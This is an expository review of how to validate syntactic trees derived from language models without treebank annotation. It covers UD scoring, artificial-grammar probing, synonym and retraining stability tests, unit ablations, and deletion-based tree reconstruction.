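Anyone who derives a tree without annotation has to decide whether to compare it with a treebank. Scoring the tree against Universal Dependencies (UD) seems to bring back the assumption that UD is correct, which deriving the tree was meant to avoid. But without the comparison, there seems to be no way to show that the tree is wrong.

The first half of the dilemma depends on what we conclude from the score. Wu and colleagues' best trees give 41.7% of the words in PUD the same head as UD does. This figure measures how often the two sets of trees agree, whatever the correct analysis of the sentences is. We assume that UD's trees are correct only if we add that BERT got the other 58.3% wrong.

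Kulmizev and Nivre similarly question whether a probe's high score on a treebank shows that the model encodes those particular trees, since researchers might be able to decode other plausible structures just as accurately. Other things being equal, they prefer methods that don't presuppose a type of tree. But they warn that avoiding predefined types of tree altogether would restrict the available methods, and they think researchers can still get valuable results with them by staying critical of them.

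This supports using a treebank as one comparison among several. Niu and colleagues' finding that BERT's trees resemble right-branching trees more than annotated ones is informative even if the Penn Treebank is wrong about English. Researchers could add SUD trees, trees from a randomly initialised BERT and trees from other language models. They would have to compare each score with the baseline for the same formalism. Kulmizev and Nivre point out that conversion between syntactic theories is usually heuristic and loses information, so scores under different formalisms are not directly comparable.

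Comparing a model's tree with several annotation schemes also gives a researcher more ways to find agreement. Wu and colleagues defend "on" as the head of "Sunday" in BERT's tree by noting that it is also the head in an older scheme, by Yamada and Matsumoto. In another sentence, which ends in "this will be a little different", they observe that "different" strongly affects the words before it, and they cite this as agreement with the annotated tree, where "different" is the head of that phrase. Under SUD, the head would be "will". They therefore count BERT as agreeing with an annotation scheme when the head is a function word in one sentence and a content word in the other.

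The combination is coherent, since Stanford Dependencies includes the same two choices. But a researcher who can choose the formalism after seeing each tree will nearly always find one that matches. The comparison is a real test if the researcher chooses the formalisms in advance and applies each to all the sentences.

The treebank can also influence the model's tree before scoring, if researchers use it to supply the root or to select a layer or attention head. Agreement with the treebank is then partly a result of that choice. The comparison also assumes that a sentence has one structure with words as its basic units. If a model has no sentence tree, all the scores may be low, but the scores alone can't show that this is the reason.

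Niu and colleagues openly accept the first half of the dilemma. They think the only satisfactory evidence of a model's knowledge is being able to use the model for a task, such as parsing, that is much harder without that knowledge. They therefore recommend going back to training on annotated trees and removing one source of information at a time to see what each contributes. This is a good way to find out how much BERT helps a program that has to produce treebank trees, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of what structure BERT has if not the treebank's.

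The second half of the dilemma holds if we define BERT's syntax as whatever perturbed masking returns. The statement that "slept" is linked to "in" in BERT's syntax could then be false only because of a bug in the code, and we would learn nothing from it about BERT beyond the measurements used to build the tree.

Researchers can stop using the treebank as the standard without taking that position, however, because they can use a derived tree to make testable predictions about the model. Murty and colleagues did this in their test with noise, which their projections could have failed. The dilemma is therefore serious only for someone who thinks that agreement with annotation is the only possible kind of evidence.

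### What "represents" can mean

Whether such a prediction is the right one to test depends on what it means for a model to represent a structure. In a talk abstract, *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that some readings of "linguistic representation" make it trivially true that language models have such representations, others make it trivially false, and an informative reading in between is harder to find than one might expect.

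Some definitions of "represents" make it almost always true that a model represents a given tree, and others make it false for every transformer. On a loose definition, a model represents a tree if some program can compute the tree from its activations. A program can usually identify the words from the activations and then run a parser on them, so almost any model would represent almost any tree that a parser can produce. Restricting the program to a simple probe only partly solves this problem. Kulmizev and Nivre cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could decode a property such as verb tense from models that had seen no variation in that property during training. On a strict definition, a model represents a tree only if it contains labelled nodes with links between them, as a parser's memory does. A transformer's activations are lists of numbers, so no experiment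 would be needed to show that the claim is false.

A less demanding literal reading concerns how internal states are organised and what effects they have. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) examines accounts on which representation depends on a structural correspondence, in which the relations between internal states mirror the relations between the things represented. Williams is interested in whether models can represent the world outside language, but the idea also applies to syntax. A structural probe tests for this kind of correspondence by checking whether distances between activations mirror distances in a tree. But a flexible enough mapping can produce correspondences almost anywhere, so a literal claim should also require that the model's later computation depends on the relations between the internal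 states.

The causal requirement is central to Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). She argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, and treats it as a potential causal-explanatory structure inside the model. For syntax, this suggests looking for one internal state that explains the model's behaviour on a family of sentences. The agreement units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found are a plausible candidate, because the same units contribute to several kinds of agreement. If they qualify, a model could literally have knowledge of agreement without ever representing a complete tree.

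Literal claims can differ in how much they require. Chen and Chin swapped the activations of main verbs and concluded that the information is causally active among the model's representations, but they left open whether the model's behaviour relies on it.

On an instrumental reading, a tree is a description that helps an observer predict what the model will do, much as beliefs do in Dennett's account. It need not correspond to anything inside the model. Trees are judged by how much behaviour they predict and how simply they do so. Two different trees could both be useful, one for predicting verb forms and another for predicting which words the model will confuse. UD might even describe BERT's behaviour better than a tree derived from BERT's own activations, because deriving a tree from activations doesn't guarantee that it predicts well.

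The phrase "natural syntax inherent in BERT" is a literal claim about what is inside the model, while Wu and colleagues' argument from the opinion task is closer to an instrumental claim that the trees are useful to another program. That usefulness can't establish that the trees are inside the model, and a mismatch with UD can't establish that the model contains no syntax trees.

Buder-Gröndahl's doubt about human grammar also has two versions. The literal version is that BERT's internal organisation is not like a grammar, and discrepancies in trees from one lossy procedure are weak evidence for that. The instrumental version is that grammatical concepts are a poor guide to what BERT does. But in *Derivational Probing*, BERT-base almost always preferred the grammatical verb form, so a human grammar predicts its choices very well, at least for agreement.

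## How to check a derived structure without an annotated answer

Attributing a derived tree to a model implies testable claims beyond the tree's shape. If a model groups "in the garden" together, a good extraction method should find such groups in a language where we know they exist. The grouping should survive when "kitchen" replaces "garden", and disrupting it should affect the model's predictions. The model should also treat the three words as a unit when a task allows it. Because each of these expectations can fail, testing them can avoid the scoring dilemma. So far, researchers have mostly applied such checks to trained probes, specially designed models or small groups of units, and seldom to trees derived from an ordinary language model.

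### Languages with a known grammar

Researchers can write a grammar themselves, generate text from it and train a model on that text. They then know the tree behind every sentence. They usually choose a context-free grammar, which consists of rules such as S → NP VP. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, and the rules are applied until only words are left. The training text contains only these words, so hidden symbols such as NP are never shown to the model.

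*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses grammars designed to be hard to parse. The hardest ones have only three words and three hidden symbols at each of five levels between the root and the words. A string can be up to 729 words long, and a short stretch of it usually fits several rules, so a reader has to consider much of the string to work out its structure. Models the size of the smallest GPT-2 still learned to continue such strings grammatically most of the time. The models can't have memorised the strings, because the hardest grammar probably generates more than 2^270 of them.

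Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict which hidden symbol is above each word at each level. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the hardest grammar, from level 6, just above the words, to level 2, just below the root.

| Model | Level 6 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
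| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, a masked model | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The random model does fairly well, partly because there are only three symbols to choose from at each level. The trained models are still far ahead at most levels, but DeBERTa's lead shrinks to 9 points near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model can predict a hidden word from about 20 surrounding words, so it has little need to parse the whole string. In the left-to-right models, the probe could recover a phrase's symbol from the activation at the phrase's last word or at the words right next to it. This is expected, since a left-to-right model has not processed the whole phrase until it reaches the last word.

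They also found that the last word of a phrase attends strongly to the last words of the nearest other phrases, even after they subtracted the average effect of distance. They take this as evidence of dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. For example, if words 1–5 form an A, words 6–9 form a B and the grammar has a rule C → A B, then words 1–9 can form a C.

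The model with fixed attention complicates this argument. Its attention weights depend only on position, yet its activations encode the hidden symbols about as well as those of the other left-to-right models. The tree can therefore be decoded even when attention does not vary with the string's content. In this model, a method that derives trees from attention would return the same tree for every string of a given length and would miss structure that a probe finds easily.

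Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied how such a computation develops during training. The inside-outside algorithm is a standard form of dynamic programming for ambiguous sentences. Its inside pass works upwards from the words. For every stretch of words and every hidden symbol, it computes the probability that the symbol would produce exactly those words. The outside pass works down from the root and computes the probability of the rest of the sentence with that symbol in the gap. Together they give the probability that a symbol covers a particular stretch:

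```
P(z covers words i to j | sentence)  =  inside(i, j, z) × outside(i, j, z) / P(sentence)
```

For example, in "The girl saw the man with the telescope", suppose a noun phrase over "the man with the telescope" has an inside probability of 0.002 and an outside probability of 0.003, and the whole sentence has a probability of 0.000024. The reading in which the man has the telescope then has a probability of 0.002 × 0.003 / 0.000024 = 25%.

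Parley's grammar has eight symbols at each level and three levels of rules, each of which replaces a symbol with two or three others. This allows 1,872 tree shapes. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence from all the words before it. Parley tested them on 27-word sentences in which every rule produces three symbols, a shape that only about one in 8,000 training sentences would have.

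Since the grammar is known, Parley could calculate how well a model can predict using only part of it. The two preceding words don't determine whether they form a group of three with the missing word or whether the group starts one word later. By Parley's formula, a model that uses only those two words is at best as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 3.4 equally likely words. For a model that distinguishes the two cases, the number falls to about two.

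During training, the loss levelled off at values close to the calculated ones. At each stage, probes could decode a particular additional hidden symbol. The symbol above words 22–24 became decodable when the loss fell to the second value, the one above words 19–21 at the next stage, and the one above words 1–9 at the last. This is better evidence than a high final probe score, because the grammar determines which symbols a model needs for each improvement, and the symbols could have become decodable in a different order.

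In models with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol above the first nine words became decodable around the middle layer. Later layers improved the prediction of the last word. Parley compares this to an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Models trained on a single tree shape didn't show this division, which suggests that it arises when a model has to work out the shape of the tree. But Parley did not intervene on the activations, and another computation that gathers information first and uses it later would produce much the same probe results.

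Knowing the grammar behind the text doesn't tell us which structure the model has learned, because different grammars can generate the same strings. A grammar that only repeats the word "a" could build "a a a" as [a [a a]] or as [[a a] a], and we couldn't tell which from the text. If a derived tree matches the known one and differs from simple baselines, we have good reason to trust the extraction method. A mismatch could mean that the method failed or that the model learned a different grammar that generates the same strings.

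Both studies used probes trained on the known trees, so they show that transformers can encode such trees but don't test whether a derivation method can find them. The tree projections of Murty and colleagues come closer to testing this. On their nested list instructions, the projected trees matched the known trees less well than right-branching trees did.

The results carry over to natural language only in part. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars that would give clean results, and don't claim to cover all context-free grammars. They found a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank too easy for their purposes. Its sentences averaged 28 tokens and had little local ambiguity, and models with about 100,000 parameters learned it to good accuracy. A model of English may therefore need much less parsing than one trained on their strings. English also has clues from word meaning that the artificial strings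 lack. So artificial grammars are most useful for rejecting extraction methods. If a method can't recover structure that a probe shows to be present in a model of a simple artificial language, there is little reason to trust its trees for English.

### Rewording and retraining

Changing a sentence's words but not its grammar should leave its derived tree unchanged. Researchers can test this without a treebank by comparing the trees derived from two such sentences. Suppose a method returns the UD tree for "She has slept in the garden" and the SUD tree for "She has slept in the kitchen". Each tree is entirely correct under one formalism, but the two share only three of their five links, so the method's self-agreement is 60%.

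La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, ran a related test on trained probes. They took sentences from six English UD treebanks and replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, using an automatic parser to help select replacements that changed the syntax as little as possible. They generated several altered versions of each sentence and kept the one that lowered the probe's score the most.

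With at most two words replaced, UUAS fell by 16 to 28 points for BERT and by 18 to 21 points for RoBERTa, depending on the layer. These are averages of worst cases, so an ordinary synonym would lower the score less. Some replacements also made the sentence ungrammatical, such as changing "Environment Canada spokeswoman" to "surround Canada spokeswoman", and we can't expect a model to find the original structure in that.

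The experiment also included GloVe and Word2Vec, older word-vector models that ignore context. Their UUAS fell by 24 and 11 points, although they had no representation of sentence structure for the new words to disturb. The probes were neural networks with around 10 million parameters, and much of the fragility may come from what they learned from the treebanks.

The rank correlation between predicted and annotated distances hardly changed, falling by less than 0.01 for every representation. La Malfa and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the correlation. It could also mean that most distances stayed roughly in order while small shifts changed which links entered the tree. Either way, a stability test should report changes in the distances as well as in the final tree.

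Training the same model again is a harder test. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) applied it to models that build a tree as part of their processing. Each model contains a parser trained without annotated trees. The parser's output affects how the rest of the model processes the words, and the parser learns because some structures lead to better predictions than others. StructFormer and UDGN produce dependency links, while GPST produces binary constituency trees.

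Arps and colleagues trained each of the three models three times on about 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The resulting structures differed considerably between runs. The table shows how closely they resembled trivial trees. The GPST figures are agreement with trees that always branch in the same direction, and the StructFormer figures are the share of words whose head is the neighbouring word on one side.

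| Run | GPST: left-branching (%) | GPST: right-branching (%) | StructFormer: previous word (%) | StructFormer: next word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 14.1 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 11.5 | 31.6 | 51.4 |

In its first run, StructFormer attached more words to the previous word than to the next, and in its third run it did the opposite. Within a run, the structures became fairly stable. After 50,000 training steps, GPST's trees had an F1 of at least 87% against those from 1,000 steps earlier. Each run therefore seems to have settled on its own way of dividing sentences, and the differences between runs are unlikely to come only from unfinished training.

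Arps and colleagues also trained the models on bracket languages, where every opening bracket must have a matching closing one and the correct structure is known. In a language with 64 types of bracket, GPST found about 88% of the known phrases in all three runs. UDGN's links agreed with 72–84% of the known links, but StructFormer's agreed with less than 8%. StructFormer's parser often gave many possible heads nearly the same probability, so its links contained little information. Yet all three models could distinguish correct strings from incorrect ones almost perfectly if the strings were no longer than those in training.

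A model can succeed at a task that depends on structure while producing a tree that barely resembles the correct one. On BLiMP, a test of English grammatical judgments, a transformer with no built-in parser scored 76.3%, compared with 69.8–73.5% for the tree-inducing models. Good grammatical judgments are weak evidence for any particular tree, even in a model designed to use one.

How much instability matters depends on the claim. If a derived tree changes when "kitchen" replaces "garden", that counts against the tree as a description of the model's syntax. If it changes after retraining, the two trained models may organise sentences differently. Such a difference would refute a claim about the "natural" syntax of an architecture, but not one about a single trained model. Arps and colleagues add that the data may leave some sentence structure ambiguous, so different training runs could produce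 equally good answers.

A method can also be stable without detecting syntax. The right-branching baseline returns the same tree after any synonym replacement and any number of training runs. A stability score therefore needs to be compared with the score for trees that the same decoder produces from random vectors. The method also needs to be tested on sentences whose structure changes. A good method should give "She has slept in the garden" and "She has slept in the kitchen" the same tree, but give "In the garden she has slept" a different one.

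### Changing the model

Suppose a derived tree links the verb to "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". If the model uses this link to choose between "is" and "are", replacing the activation for "cabinet" with one from a sentence with "cabinets" should have a large effect on the choice. Replacing the activation for "keys" with one from a sentence with "key" should have a smaller effect. If the opposite happens, the link doesn't describe how the model chooses the verb form, although it might still matter for another prediction.

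Large experiments have intervened on units but have not tested a derived tree. For each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that differed most. When they repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentence pairs, the two sets of units overlapped by 63–95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% for a random choice.

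They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on sentence pairs they had not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The average drop per model ranged from 20.9 points for Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, so the evidence that these units matter is strong for some models and very weak for others.

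The test also put linguistic categories at risk. BLiMP's designers had sorted the phenomena into 12 categories on theoretical grounds. If the models treat a category as one thing, its phenomena should share units:

| Category | Average overlap between its phenomena (%) |
|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these gardens") | 68.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") | 40.3 |
| Agreement of pronouns ("girls", "themselves") | 23.1 |
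| Quantifiers | 2.1 |

The three agreement categories passed, and several others did not. Phenomena involving quantifiers each had consistent units but shared very few. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also examined subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and found that languages with more similar grammar shared more units. Derived trees need tests like these, which use no annotated trees and can contradict the linguists' categories, as the quantifier results did.

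However, the method still relies on linguistic knowledge, because it needs sentence pairs that linguists have judged. Removing a unit shows that it contributes to a judgment but doesn't reveal what it encodes. The comparison with random units is necessary because many kinds of damage make a model worse. An intervention that improves performance is harder to dismiss as damage. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) reports that manipulating shared syntactic components improved a model's acceptability judgments.

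Neither experiment shows whether the components belong to a tree. To support a whole tree, researchers would need to intervene on many of its links and show that the effects are consistent with one another. Disrupting "in the garden" as a phrase, for example, should affect predictions that depend on the phrase more than predictions that depend only on "garden".

### Rebuilding trees from deleted words

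Researchers can also build a tree from behavioural data. In *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, people and language models had to infer from one example which words to delete from a new sentence. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, the 372 human participants were native speakers of Chinese or English, or bilingual in both, and the models included ChatGPT.

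Suppose the task's example shortens "They read in the library" to "They read", and the new sentence is "She has slept in the garden". Someone might delete the phrase "in the garden", the last three words, or everything after the verb, and all three rules give "She has slept". The results differ for "She has slept in the old garden", where the phrase rule removes four words but the rule that counts from the end removes "the old garden" and leaves "in" behind.

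Both people and models tended to delete constituents, meaning whole phrases, rather than other strings of words. A simple sequence model given the words' properties and positions showed no such tendency. The rules participants inferred differed between Chinese and English. People's rate of deleting constituents stayed about the same over 24 tests, so they probably didn't acquire the habit during the experiment.

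The researchers used the deletions to rebuild a constituency tree for each sentence. The logic is that words people or models often delete together are likely to form a phrase. Here are invented counts for 100 responses to the running example, with one simple way to turn them into a tree:

| Deleted words | Responses |
|---|---|
| in the garden | 45 |
| the garden | 15 |
| slept in the garden | 10 |
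| has slept | 8 |
| has slept in the garden | 5 |
| anything else | 17 |

"Has slept" and "slept in the garden" overlap without one containing the other, so a tree can include only one of them. The tree whose phrases were deleted most often in total is [She [has [slept [in [the garden]]]]], with 75 responses. The best tree with "has slept" accounts for 73, so, as with perturbed masking, a small difference in the data can determine part of the tree.

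The researchers compared the rebuilt trees with constituency trees from linguistic analysis and found them partly consistent. They also needed linguistic analysis to decide which deletions counted as constituents. They therefore still used annotated trees for scoring, though not for training. One could avoid annotated trees by building a tree from half of the responses and counting how many responses in the other half delete a phrase in that tree. If the invented tree above accounted for 75% of new responses and random trees for far fewer, it would predict behaviour whether or not linguists accepted it.

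This approach works for models whose activations are not public. It is also better suited than a probe to testing whether people and models group words similarly, because both can be given the same instructions, as people and ChatGPT were in the main experiment. But it shows only how a model groups words when asked to delete some. ChatGPT was presumably trained on many grammar lessons and shortened sentences, and it could use what it learned from them without building the same tree when it predicts ordinary text. To connect the deletions to how a model processes ordinary text, researchers would have to derive a second tree from an open model's activations and test whether it predicts that model's deletions.

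### Choosing between annotated and derived structure

The checks make derived structure more credible, but they also add to its cost. The table sets the two approaches side by side.

| | Annotated trees | Model-derived structure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Months or years of expert work for a new treebank; little for an existing one, apart from training probes | No annotation, but more computation: perturbed masking needs 210 masked versions of a 20-word sentence, and the checks need further experiments |
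| Coverage of languages | 186 languages in UD as of November 2025, with treebanks of very different sizes | Any language the model handles, though decoders designed for English may not suit it |
| Comparability across models | Every model faces the same trees, but probes may suit some models better than others | Trees can be compared directly only if the same procedure is fair to both models; perturbed masking is not fair to left-to-right models |
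| Hidden assumptions | The formalism, words as units, usually one tree for the finished sentence | The distance, layer and decoder, and usually also words as units and a tree as the form |
| Ways of being wrong | The annotation contains errors; the model has a different structure; the probe learned the task itself | The decoder created the structure; word associations look like syntax; the model doesn't use the structure |

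Annotated trees are the better choice when the question is about those trees. A developer who wants to know which model will make the best UD parser needs UD trees. Annotated trees are also better for a researcher who asks in which layer subjects become easiest to recover, as long as the answer names the formalism and includes baselines.

Derived structure is useful for investigating whether a model groups words in a way that no existing formalism describes. A probe trained on UD can show that something is missing from UD, but it can't supply the alternative. The derived tree is a hypothesis here, and the most relevant tests are rewording and intervention. A test on an artificial language should come first, because it can expose a faulty extraction method before anyone interprets the method's output for English.

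For a language without a treebank, a researcher could calibrate a derivation method on related languages that have one and then apply it to the new language. This still relies on annotation, but much less than a new treebank would require. However, a preference tuned to one word order may distort the structure derived for a language with another. Kim and colleagues' right-branching preference would presumably lower scores for Japanese, where verbs come last and phrases mostly branch to the left.

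Some questions can be studied without a complete tree. Yao and colleagues, for example, studied how a model chooses between "is" and "are" by intervening on a small circuit. Agarwal and colleagues found that whole-tree probe scores barely predicted such choices across models, so this question may not require a better tree, whether annotated or derived from activations.
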